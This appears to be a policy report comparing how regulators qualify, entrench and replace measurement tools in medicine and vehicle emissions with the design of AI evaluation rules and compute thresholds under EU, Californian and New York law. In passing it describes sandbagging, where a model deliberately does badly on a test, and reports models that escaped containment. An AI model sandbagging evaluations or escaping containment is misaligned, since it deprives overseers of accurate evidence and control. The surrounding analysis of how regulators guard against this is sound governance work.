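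The committee lets companies use stride velocity as a primary endpoint only in trials that aim to show a drug is better than its comparator. It said that a good result on stride velocity alone should not count as success, and that established secondary endpoints have to be consistent with it. It already applied the same caution to the six-minute walk test. It also lowered the minimum age from five to four after the public consultation produced data showing that four-year-olds wore the device as reliably as slightly older children.

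All the data in the developer's second package came from a device called ActiMyo, but by then there was a smaller successor, Syde, which could fit younger children and addressed some patients' complaints about how ActiMyo looked. In 2019 the EMA had asked for bridging data if a change of sensor might significantly affect the measurement. The developer explained that Syde had the same core sensors and worked in the same way. The committee accepted stride velocity from any wearable device whose accuracy and reliability had been established.

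This case is strong evidence against the idea that official status keeps a measure from changing. In a little over four years, the committee gave stride velocity a larger role and opened it to younger children, and it did not tie the measure to the device that had produced the data. But the committee only added an option, so companies can still use the six-minute walk test. The change also had a sponsor willing to collect the data. Developers have an interest in getting their own measures promoted, but nobody has a comparable interest in getting an outdated one withdrawn.

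### AIM-NASH and the locked tool

AIM-NASH is AI software that scores liver biopsies in drug trials. It measures patients rather than AI systems, but as with AI evaluations, its makers can improve it at any time, and each new version may give slightly different results.

The disease it deals with is MASH, called NASH until recently, in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. To judge a drug, pathologists examine small liver samples under a microscope and grade them using the NASH Clinical Research Network's system. They give 0 to 3 points for fat, 0 to 3 for inflammation and 0 to 2 for swollen liver cells, and rate scarring separately from 0 to 4. Even experts often disagree, particularly about inflammation and swollen cells, and training has not eliminated the disagreement.

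PathAI, a Boston company, built AIM-NASH to make the grading more consistent. According to the EMA, its model learned from more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, who assessed over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials. One part of the software marks features such as fat and scar tissue on a scanned slide. Another part, trained on the scores of ten expert pathologists, turns the pattern of those features into grades. A pathologist then reviews each grade and accepts or rejects it.

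To validate the tool, PathAI treated the consensus of a panel of pathologists as the right answer and compared how closely pathologists matched it with and without the tool. With the tool, they did at least about as well on fat and scarring, and better on inflammation and swollen cells. In February 2025 the EMA's committee adopted *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), which lets companies use the tool with a single pathologist in mid- and late-stage trials to select patients and judge the drug.

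The qualification covers only the version that PathAI submitted, in what the committee called its "locked" state. This restriction makes sense because a trial compares biopsies taken before and after treatment. If PathAI updated the software in between, a patient's liver might seem to improve when only the program had changed.

The difficulty comes when PathAI wants to release a better version. Companies can amend the licence of an approved medicine through a "variation", but the committee noted that no "Qualification Variation" existed for tools. Each drug company that uses an updated AIM-NASH therefore has to document even minor changes in its own application. If five companies use the tool, regulators could receive five accounts of the same update, which is the sort of duplication that qualification is supposed to prevent.

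The committee suggested that PathAI might do better to seek qualification again for major changes, or for many small ones that add up. PathAI's own list of potentially major changes includes some that are routine for a software company, such as new equipment, security changes and improvements to existing features.

The science of comparing versions looks manageable, but a procedure is missing. PathAI submitted research in which the tool had rescored biopsies from several completed trials. Some results shifted noticeably, but in both directions, and the committee saw no sign of systematic bias. PathAI could compare an old version with a new one in the same way, by running both on stored slides, an option researchers don't have with the Hamilton scale.

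Locking the software does not guarantee that it stays accurate. The committee warned that machine-learning models can lose accuracy as the data, scanners or procedures around them change, and that people usually cannot predict how fast. It found no established guidance for managing the problem. For now, it asked drug companies to report the tool's continuing performance in their applications.

The context of use also specifies a single scanner, the Aperio AT2, so a laboratory that switched to another model would fall outside the qualification. Qualifying one program working with one machine leaves AIM-NASH much less room for improvement than stride velocity, for which the committee qualified a quantity and let companies choose the device.

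The scoring system may be harder to replace than the software. Researchers published it in 2005, long before PathAI applied. PathAI trained AIM-NASH to reproduce pathologists' scores on that system and tested it against their consensus, so the tool can make grading more consistent but cannot show whether the grades measure the right things. The GRID-HAMD similarly gave clinicians clearer instructions for the Hamilton scale and kept all 17 items. If researchers devised a better way to grade liver damage, PathAI would have to retrain and revalidate the tool.

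This scoring system became the standard through custom, not qualification. But the EMA's decision gave companies a new reason to keep using it, because they can now get more reliable scores with fewer pathologists. A regulator can thus strengthen an old measure's position without deciding that it is the best available.

The FDA (2025) announced its own qualification of AIM-NASH on 8 December 2025, the first it had given to an AI tool. The agency relied on studies in which pathologists using the software agreed with an expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. The tool applies the same scoring system in the United States, where a pathologist also makes the final decision.

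The American process took far longer. PathAI first met the FDA about the tool in January 2020 and submitted its letter of intent that April, more than five and a half years before the decision. Michael Montalto, who helped take AIM-NASH through the process as PathAI's chief scientific officer and now works at the drug company Amgen, blamed long gaps between the stages and uncertainty about what validation the agency would accept. Pink Sheet reported him saying that developers have little incentive to take part, because technology moves so quickly that a tool may have no market after five years. This problem would be even worse for AI evaluations, because one that took five years to qualify would arrive several generations of models late.

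The United States has the kind of procedure that the EMA's committee found missing. Under the 2020 guidance, PathAI could propose an updated AIM-NASH by submitting a qualification plan. It is unclear whether the EMA has created anything similar since its opinion.

### The reform proposals of 2026

The white paper from Friends of Cancer Research is the fullest recent proposal for making American qualification more flexible. Most of its working group came from drug companies and research organisations, and the members included Montalto and PathAI's Katy Wack. They had direct experience of the programme's delays and an interest in making tools easier to qualify and extend.

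The group complains that a qualified biomarker is hard to extend to a closely related use. If the FDA has qualified a blood marker for selecting patients with one liver disease, researchers who want to use it in a similar disease may have to repeat much of the original process. The group wants the FDA to accept a smaller body of new evidence that builds on the old. It also suggests that requestors could agree with the FDA in advance on which extensions they expect to seek and what evidence each would need. The FDA already allows such plans for changes to medical devices.

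The group also wants the FDA to separate a biomarker from the technology that measures it. Laboratories that replaced an older genetic test with newer sequencing machines would then have to show that the machines measure the gene accurately, but would not need to prove the gene's link to the disease again, because that link would not have changed.

This would help with some of the problems with AIM-NASH, at least in the United States. A new version of the software, or a new scanner, could be justified by evidence that it produces the same grades as the old one. But this wouldn't fix any flaws in the scoring system, and separating that system from the software would make it easier to keep using it with new technology.

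The most ambitious proposal would replace the single qualification decision with four levels of recognition. At the first level, the FDA would confirm only that a tool measures something accurately. At the second, it would recognise early evidence that the measurement is scientifically credible. The third would support defined uses in drug development, and the fourth would be full qualification for use across many drug programmes. Developers could enter at whichever level their evidence supported. Congress would have to amend section 507, because the current law provides for one decision on a complete package.

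Levels like these could make an established tool easier to challenge. A rival could have some official standing before full qualification, and companies might be more willing to try it alongside the old measure. But the FDA would be giving some status to many more tools at an earlier stage, when they are more likely to turn out badly. Its staff, who already struggle to keep up, would then have more decisions to revisit.

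The group asks for dedicated funding and for deadlines that the FDA would be accountable for meeting. Shorter reviews would help replacement tools as much as original ones. The Pink Sheet reported that the FDA and drug companies had agreed on draft language about drug development tools in their user fee negotiations. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA released its proposed commitments for fiscal years 2028 to 2032 on 13 August. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), the FDA would integrate what it has learned from biomarker qualification and several other programmes as part of a general shift from pilot projects to routine practice. That might speed up reviews, but it would not by itself make anyone responsible for rechecking tools the agency has already qualified.

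One of the group's requests could make old tools harder to remove. Companies complain that they cannot be sure FDA reviewers will honour a qualification, and the group wants the agency to confirm that reviewers should not reopen the underlying evidence when a company uses a tool within its context of use. This would make qualification more valuable, but it would also remove an informal safeguard, since a reviewer who doubts an ageing tool can now ask a company for more evidence. The agency would then have to rely more on its formal power to rescind qualifications.

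Yet the white paper contains no proposals for rescission, expiry dates or regular review of qualified tools. Nearly all its recommendations would help tools gain qualified status or extend it. The outside proposal to update benchmarks under the EU's AI Act every six months goes further on this point than either American drug law or the plans to reform it. With a fixed review date, officials would look at a test again without anyone first having to prove it was failing.

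## The view that law should set aims and leave the tests open

A law can require a developer to show, for example, that its model gives a novice little help in making a chemical weapon, and leave the choice of test to official guidance, outside evaluators or the developer itself. If somebody later builds a better test, developers can use it without waiting for a regulator to withdraw the old one.

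The argument for this approach is mostly about speed. A legislature may take years to amend a statute. A regulator can usually amend its own regulations faster, though in the United States it normally has to publish a proposal and answer public comments first. Guidance is easier to change, and evaluators can rewrite a question set in weeks. On this view, statutes should therefore contain only aims that will still make sense in twenty years.

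Drug regulation evolved partly in this way. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe how the FDA's standards for reviewing drugs developed alongside pharmacology, and how cancer researchers shaped the agency's idea of testing drugs in phases. If Congress had written the best trial design of the 1930s into law, the agency would have found those ideas much harder to adopt.

Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that AI testing is mature enough for drug-style approval. Regulators know that many drugs can injure the liver, and have established ways to measure the injury and estimate how often it will happen. Nobody has a comparable account of how an advanced AI model might cause harm. If officials had to name an AI test now, they would be choosing among methods that their own experts expect to improve on.

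A law that leaves the test open can still be strict. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that evaluators usually give a model a safer substitute for the dangerous task and treat its failure as evidence that it is safe. That reasoning holds only if the evaluators have thought of every serious route to harm, if a model that fails the substitute would also fail the real task, and if they have drawn out everything the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart want the law to make developers state and defend such assumptions, with outside experts checking the defence and development stopping if it is inadequate. They think developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions, especially for models that might act on their own, so their proposal could be much stricter than a named test with a pass mark.

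### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Article 55 requires their providers to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Those two demands can conflict, because tests have usually been around for a while before anyone standardises them.

Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted its part on evaluations, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models and thought it might influence practice elsewhere.

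The code calls for evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art" without naming a specific test. Its examples of suitable methods include question sets, benchmarks, human uplift studies and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Companies also have to do some open-ended testing, in case the model does something nobody thought to look for.

The code is much more specific about how companies carry out a test. Their results must be valid and reproducible. Evaluators must draw out the model's full abilities (called elicitation), getting at least as much from it as a likely attacker could. If criminals would give a model hacking tools and let it try many times, a company can't ask it one plain question and report that it failed. Evaluators must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

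Evaluation teams should have adequate access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless the company has searched and found none, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. A company needs the outsiders' permission to train its models on material from their test runs.

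None of these requirements depends on a particular benchmark, so a company could replace all its tests and still follow the code. But benchmark scores can determine whether a company has to do some of the work. To count as similarly safe or safer, a new model must score no higher than a reference model, within a negligible margin, on benchmarks of general ability and of the relevant danger. If it qualifies, the company can skip outside evaluation for that risk.

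On a saturated benchmark, a far more capable successor might score no higher than the reference model. The code offers some protection by requiring that the benchmarks be state of the art and that the company have no other reason to think the risk has materially increased. But it leaves the company to judge, in the first instance, whether a benchmark is still state of the art.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies took effect on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before then. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had backed a call for 100 staff in the AI safety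 unit.

Enforcement has begun with questions about what companies did. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel, made up of independent experts appointed in June 2026, contributed questions to information requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic after models escaped containment. In November the panel was still working out what it should do about evaluations. European officials therefore have little experience of telling a company that its chosen test is out of date.

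### California, New York and Congress

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers more freedom than the European code does. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, developers with annual revenues above $500 million that build the most compute-intensive models must publish a report on each model they release and a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill sets no particular standards for these documents, but developers must explain how they assess and reduce the risks and must not make materially false statements about how they do so.

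A developer could therefore probably comply by choosing a weak test and describing it honestly. Outsiders could read the description and criticise the test, but the law doesn't make any official responsible for replacing it with a better one.

New York's RAISE Act follows much the same approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers will have to publish and follow frameworks for managing risk, file disclosures and report safety incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power. The department might use that power to issue more detailed rules on evaluations,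 which it could then revise without new legislation.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would make developers submit advanced systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and it leaves the design of the tests to the department. President Trump's executive order on AI likewise told agencies to develop a benchmarking process for cyber capabilities but did not name a benchmark. It is less clear whether any federal bill introduced in 2026 names a test.

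### The number these laws do fix

Legislators have been less flexible about which models the rules cover. They have mostly set thresholds based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26.

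Training compute is an attractive measure because a developer can estimate it before training, when there is no model to benchmark. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in the EU's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed that companies notify the EU when they commit resources to a training run. Compute also tends to rise with capability, though only loosely, and it has no maximum, so it can't saturate as a set of questions can.

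The threshold still has to be defined carefully. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California counts the computing power used in the original training run and in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Otherwise a developer could stay under the threshold by doing less training in the first run and more afterwards.

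A fixed threshold becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper and developers spend more on training. The EU's threshold covered only a handful of models when the Act passed. The research group Epoch AI later identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above it, in a list running to about mid-2025, and could not rule out another 22. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028.

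These counts make the problem look slightly worse than it was in 2025. The code's drafters had assumed that its obligations would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list, eight of which were OpenAI's, came from 12 developers, and some of those developers may not sell their models in Europe. So the threshold still covered roughly the intended number of companies, although the drafters had good reason to warn that this would not last.

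Models are also passing California's higher threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI dates the first to February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

The threshold can also miss models it should catch. As developers find more efficient methods, they can get the same capability from less training, so a model below the threshold may match an older one above it. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer during use, which adds nothing to the training total.

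Outsiders also have trouble checking how much compute was used to train a model. When developers published too little information, Epoch AI estimated the training compute of some language models from their benchmark scores, even though legislators had chosen compute partly to avoid relying on benchmarks. In tests on models whose compute was known, those estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model estimated at 1.6 × 10^25 operations could easily be on either side of the EU's threshold.

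### Who can change the threshold

In Europe, the Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Under Article 51, it "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a measure the Commission writes under powers in an existing law. The European Parliament or the member states can block a delegated act but do not have to pass it. The same provision lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators.

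*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, July 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states that September on its plans for the threshold. France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and wanted companies to be able to argue that a model above the threshold was not dangerous. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, February 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change.

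The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force from 27 July, then amended the AI Act itself, postponing the rules for high-risk systems and making several other changes. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of that date, still has the threshold at 10^25, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it since.

This is a problem for the view that flexible procedures keep the law up to date. The Commission had the power to act, a legal duty to do so when necessary, and support from experts and governments. But raising the threshold would release some companies from expensive duties. Of the models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would remain above a threshold of 10^26, so the change is hard to treat as a technical update. The Commission may also have had good reasons to wait, since companies had planned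 around the existing threshold and the rules had only just become enforceable.

The EU's compute threshold at least creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below it as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and a company whose model is above it can argue for an exemption. The code's drafters wanted the exemption route to be faster and more reliable.

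California has made its number harder to change, because only the legislature can amend the definitions. The state's Department of Technology must review them each year and advise the legislature, with the first assessment due by 1 January 2027. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have been more flexible. Committee amendments described in an analysis for the California Assembly would have let a new state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

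MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that New York's original bill used a more complicated definition, which required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. The final version adopts California's definition. This makes compliance simpler for developers, but if California's legislature changes its threshold, New York may have to act separately to keep the two laws aligned.

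### How the FDA dropped the general safety test

Supporters of open wording often assume that a test is hard to remove once the rules name it. The general safety test for biological products, such as vaccines, is a good case for checking this assumption because its history has a clear end.

The FDA's regulations required manufacturers of biological products to inject samples of each batch into at least two mice and two guinea pigs, and to watch the animals for a week. A batch passed if every animal survived, none lost weight and none reacted unexpectedly. The test was meant to catch poisonous contaminants, including ones nobody had thought to look for. It was already old when the FDA added it to its regulations in 1973, after taking over the regulation of these products.

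The week-long test on four animals became obsolete as manufacturers gained better control over production and more specific tests for particular contaminants, rather than through any single invention. By 1987, for example, the FDA had published a guideline on using an extract of horseshoe crab blood to detect bacterial toxins. That method mainly replaced a separate test in rabbits, but it could measure one known danger far more precisely than the four-animal test could.

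The FDA acknowledged the change gradually. In 1996 it exempted several kinds of biotechnology product, including monoclonal antibodies, that manufacturers could characterise well by other means. In 2003 it exempted cell therapies and let manufacturers of other products apply for an exemption. In August 2014 it proposed abolishing the requirement. It published the final rule in July 2015, and the requirement ended the following month. By then the FDA considered the test either a duplicate of requirements in each product's licence or no longer necessary.

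The general requirement lasted 19 years after the FDA decided that some products did not need it. That figure overstates the delay for other products, because a method that works for a purified antibody may not work for a vaccine made from killed bacteria. The exemptions also reduced the harm. Still, inventing a replacement does not seem to have required most of those years.

The FDA dropped the test less than a year after proposing to do so. It acted as part of a wider review of old regulations, following a 2011 presidential order, and had no new rival test to adopt. The long delay came before the proposal, when no one had to decide whether the rule was still useful.

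The FDA relied on the controls and tests in each product's licence rather than replacing the old test with another universal one. This is close to what supporters of open wording recommend for AI. It was possible because officials only had to know whether each product was safe, so they didn't need to compare a vaccine with an antibody on a single scale.

### How Europe replaced its car emissions test

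Comparison mattered much more for cars. Governments used official emissions figures to set taxes and to check whether manufacturers had met their carbon dioxide targets, and buyers used the fuel figures to choose between models. Europe therefore replaced one named test with another, which took much longer.

The old test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), ran a car on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds. Its urban part dated from 1970, and officials added a faster section around 1990. The cycle lasted about 20 minutes, with gentle acceleration and long periods at constant speed. By the 2000s, it poorly predicted how much fuel cars used on the road.

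A 2007 European regulation already required the Commission to keep the test cycles under review and to adapt them if they no longer reflected real driving. Work on a worldwide replacement began at the United Nations soon afterwards. Countries agreed on the technical rules for the new procedure, known as WLTP, in March 2014, and the EU put them into law in 2017. The new test applied to new types of car from September 2017 and to nearly all new cars from September 2018. Manufacturers' carbon dioxide targets were not based on it until 2021.

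Europe first required the use of a new emissions test about ten years after the law called for the old one to be adapted, and it took about fourteen years to move the emissions targets to the new test. By comparison, GPT-4 was less than four years old at the end of 2026.

Designing a better test took some of that time. Several countries wanted a common procedure, so researchers collected driving data from different parts of the world and negotiators had to agree on how to combine them. The new cycle lasts 30 minutes, covers about twice the distance of the old one and reaches higher speeds.

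The emissions targets caused a further delay. The EU had based them on NEDC results, and the same car usually emitted more carbon dioxide on the new test. If officials had changed the test and kept the numbers, they would have made the targets stricter without openly deciding to. The Commission therefore developed a way to convert results, and regulators used the converted figures until new targets replaced the old ones. National governments that taxed cars by their official emissions had a similar problem.

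Both cases show official tests outlasting their usefulness, but they suggest different causes. The general safety test lasted because nobody had to reconsider it. The Commission had to reconsider the NEDC, and the law already stated the aim of reflecting real driving, but other rules and taxes depended on the test's results. An AI law that named a benchmark once and used the score for nothing else would probably be easier to fix than one that named no benchmark, if other laws, contracts and insurance policies all relied on the same benchmark.

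Neither case shows how long the tests would have lasted without official status. Both may also have been unusual, since people write more often about rules that stayed in force too long than about rules that officials updated on time.

### Objections to leaving the choice open

The obvious objection is that developers will choose tests that make their models look good. In tests of dangerous capabilities, a low score makes a model look safer, and a developer can get one by putting less effort into the testing. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt. Evaluators who give it one attempt will usually record a failure, but if they give it five independent attempts and count any success, it will pass about 67% of the time. They could report either result honestly, but an official with a cut-off of 50% would draw opposite conclusions from the two.

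Developers make different choices of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about elicitation with the European code's provisions on it. The reported practices include letting a model use more computation in cyber tests and giving results for five attempts at a biology task. A reader who saw only the headline scores would not know which methods produced them.

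The code regulates how much effort evaluators make. It requires them to match a likely attacker's methods, and it brings in outsiders who do not depend on the company's own tests. Companies can go without outside evaluators if a search finds none, which weakens the second safeguard. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators need, held by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules.

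Good rules do little if nobody checks what companies report. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers objected that the most demanding duties in the EU's rules rest on companies' own declarations. They wanted officials to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. Naming a test in the rules would not remove this problem, since a company could still run the test badly or misreport the results. But an official can check a familiar test more quickly than one a company has designed itself.

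Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug regulators are in a stronger position because they can refuse approval, which lets them insist on particular evidence and inspect how a company produced it. California's law gives officials no such veto. The Commission has some of the same leverage because it can restrict a model's access to the European market, but it has not yet shown how it will use that power when it disagrees with a company about a test.

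Open wording also makes models harder to compare. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessors design their studies and analyse their results differently because no technical standards exist for evaluations of advanced models, and that this makes results hard to compare. The forum is an association of leading AI developers, which generally benefit from flexibility, so this admission carries some weight.

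Supporters can reply that much of AI safety does not need a ranking. To decide whether one model is safe enough to release, officials need strong evidence about that model, as the FDA needs about a vaccine. A test designed around the model's tools and likely users could give them better evidence than a standard benchmark. The reply is weaker when a rule depends on a common cut-off or when governments want to know whether the whole industry is becoming more dangerous. Then developers would need to run at least some of the same tests under the same conditions, as carmakers do.

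Even if the law leaves the tests open, a standard could emerge without anyone having examined it. Companies that don't know what "state of the art" requires may copy whatever the leading developers do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a free template for the safety framework the European code requires, including standards for model evaluations. METR warns that nobody has reviewed the template for legal compliance. There is no evidence that it has become a standard, but if many companies copied it, officials might come to expect its methods, and no regulator would have a formal duty to review them.

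The European code has some protection against this. Companies have to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think the framework no longer works. The code's drafters also urged the Commission to review the code regularly, such as every two years, and to issue guidance in between. These reviews could reveal an outdated test, but they concern a company's framework or the code as a whole, and nobody has to publish a finding on whether a particular benchmark still works.

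Leaving the choice of tests open also does not ensure that anyone will build good ones. Esposito and Zhang argue that private companies will spend too little on them, because a good test benefits governments, buyers and competitors who don't pay for it. They also expect useful questions to become more expensive as models improve, since fewer experts will be able to write questions that the best models can't answer. They propose sustained public or quasi-public funding for pools of hidden, regularly replaced questions, with independent oversight and published procedures.

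A government could pay for such a pool without writing it into law. Officials could then change the questions without amending legislation, and developers might use them voluntarily if they were good. But a developer whose model did badly could decline to use the pool, so governments might come under pressure to make it compulsory.

Europe may bring back official tests through harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under the AI Act, companies can rely on the code until such a standard exists. Once it does, the law will presume that a company following the standard has met the duties it covers. A standard could describe general methods, as the code does, but if it specified particular tests, those tests would have a status very close to qualification.

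## Does official status or mere precedent keep old measures in use?

The Hamilton scale became the usual test of antidepressants without being officially qualified. If other old measures have lasted as long without official qualification, then qualification can't be what kept them in use, and defenders of qualification may be right that it would make such measures easier to replace.

The ADAS-Cog in Alzheimer's disease, the six-minute walk test in Duchenne muscular dystrophy and the EDSS in multiple sclerosis each dominated trials for years, though each has well-known faults and a serious rival. None of them is among the seven clinical outcome assessments that the FDA had qualified by October 2024, according to *Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?* (Yang, Bousnina and colleagues, 2025). They are also not among the pending projects in the FDA's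 *Clinical Outcome Assessments (COA) Qualification Program Submissions*, a list the agency stopped updating in July 2021. The EMA does not appear to have qualified them as endpoints either.

### The ADAS-Cog in Alzheimer's disease

The cognitive part of the Alzheimer's Disease Assessment Scale, or ADAS-Cog, dates from 1984. A tester asks the patient to do tasks such as recalling a list of words, naming objects and following simple instructions, and scores the errors on 11 items for a total between 0 and 70. Trials of tacrine, the first drug that the FDA approved for Alzheimer's disease, used the scale, as did trials of later drugs such as donepezil. The FDA's 1990 draft guidelines had asked for a benefit both on an objective test of cognition and in a clinician's overall judgement. The ADAS-Cog met the first requirement, and after tacrine's approval in 1993 it was the obvious choice for later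 trials.

The ADAS-cog's main weakness is that many of its items are too easy. *The ADAS-cog in Alzheimer's disease clinical trials* (Cano, Posner and colleagues, 2010) examined the scores of 1,421 people with mild to moderate disease. On seven of the 11 items, 40% to 64% of patients already had the best possible score. A patient who names every object correctly can't improve on that item, and she may have trouble with money or appointments long before she gets an object wrong. The problem is worse in early disease, where companies now test many new drugs. As with the Hamilton scale, the total score did better than the individual items. It had no such ceiling, and people who took the test twice got similar totals.

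The ADAS-Cog's main rival is the Clinical Dementia Rating, whose "sum of boxes" score covers daily life as well as thinking. A clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then rates six areas, including memory, judgement and personal care, from 0 to 3. In 2013 the FDA suggested in draft guidance on early Alzheimer's disease that this score might serve as the only primary endpoint. The first version of the rating came out in 1982, so it is no newer than the ADAS-Cog.

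Companies then moved toward the sum of boxes. The main trial of lecanemab, which reported in 2022, used it as the primary endpoint and a 14-item ADAS-Cog as a secondary one. Novo Nordisk's two large trials of semaglutide, which failed in November 2025, also used the sum of boxes. But companies still use the older ADAS-Cog. Eli Lilly judged donanemab by a score that combines a 13-item ADAS-Cog with a scale of daily activities. Cassava Sciences used a 12-item version as one of two primary endpoints for simufilam, which failed in trials that reported in November 2024 and March 2025.

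The 2013 guidance may not have caused the change, because companies were moving to patients with milder disease at the same time and would have needed a different measure anyway. It is also unclear how much the old scale's weakness still matters. In the lecanemab trial, patients on the drug declined about 27% less than those on placebo by the sum of boxes and about 26% less by the 14-item ADAS-Cog. The items added to the old scale may have fixed much of its weakness, or the trial, with almost 1,800 patients, may have been large enough to detect the effect with either measure.

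### The six-minute walk test in Duchenne muscular dystrophy

Lung specialists introduced the six-minute walk in 1982 as a shorter version of a 12-minute test. PTC Therapeutics brought it into Duchenne trials in about 2008 to test its drug ataluren. Regulators had not yet approved any Duchenne drug, but they knew the test from other conditions, such as high blood pressure in the lungs.

In Duchenne, the result depends heavily on which boys a company recruits. Boys under about seven often walk further each year because they are growing, even though the disease is progressing. Older boys who still walk well may change little in a year, while those who walk badly may stop walking. In PTC's second large trial, with 230 boys, those on ataluren lost 13 metres less over 48 weeks than those on placebo, a difference that could easily have been chance. Among boys who could walk between 300 and 400 metres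 at the start, the difference was 43 metres. Boys who started above or below that range did slightly worse on the drug than on placebo.

PTC argued that the test could detect a benefit only in the middle group, which the company had specified in advance. A sceptic could answer that ataluren did not work and that the middle group had done better by chance, and the trial could not show which explanation was right.

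One alternative is the North Star Ambulatory Assessment, in which a physiotherapist scores 17 activities, such as hopping and getting up from the floor, from 0 to 2. Others measure how long a boy takes to stand up or climb four stairs. In its 2018 guidance on Duchenne, the FDA said it had no set of required or recommended outcome measures and would consider new ones.

Several of the main trials since then have used a primary endpoint other than the walk test. Santhera's vamorolone, which the FDA approved in 2023, succeeded in a trial that measured how fast boys stood up, and Italfarmaco's givinostat, approved in 2024, succeeded in one that measured how long they took to climb four stairs. Sarepta used the North Star score in a trial of its gene therapy, reported in 2023, and the speed of climbing four steps in a trial of two older drugs, reported in November 2025. The walk test remains common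 as a secondary endpoint.

The FDA had not qualified any of these replacements. In July 2021 its list of Duchenne projects included a video assessment and ActiMyo, the device used to measure stride velocity, but both were still at the letter-of-intent stage. So a measure that had spread by precedent lost much of its position in roughly a decade without a formal procedure to remove it. This counts against the claims that established measures can hardly be replaced and that replacing them requires qualification.

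### The EDSS in multiple sclerosis

Multiple sclerosis damages the brain and spinal cord and can affect walking, sight, hand movements and thinking. The neurologist John Kurtzke published the Expanded Disability Status Scale, or EDSS, in 1983. A clinician examines the patient and gives a score from 0 (normal) to 10 (death from the disease). Above about 4, the score depends mainly on walking, so a patient can lose much of the use of her hands with little effect on her score.

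Clinicians who score the same patient often disagree. *Systematic literature review and validity evaluation of the Expanded Disability Status Scale* (Meyer-Moock, Feng and colleagues, 2014), which covers 120 publications, reports kappa values between 0.32 and 0.76. Kappa measures agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce. Almost all studies found good agreement when they counted scores up to 1.5 points apart as a match, but researchers commonly treat a one-point rise as real worsening. Requiring the rise to last for several months removes some but not all of the error.

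The rival came from the National Multiple Sclerosis Society in the United States, which held a workshop on better measures in 1993 and then set up a task force. *The MSOAC approach to developing performance outcomes* (LaRocca, Hudson and colleagues, 2018) reports that the task force preferred timed tests to clinicians' ratings because they were more reliable. The task force proposed the Multiple Sclerosis Functional Composite (MSFC), which has three parts. The patient walks 25 feet, puts nine pegs into holes and takes them out again, and adds each number in a spoken series to the one before. Agreement between testers was 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

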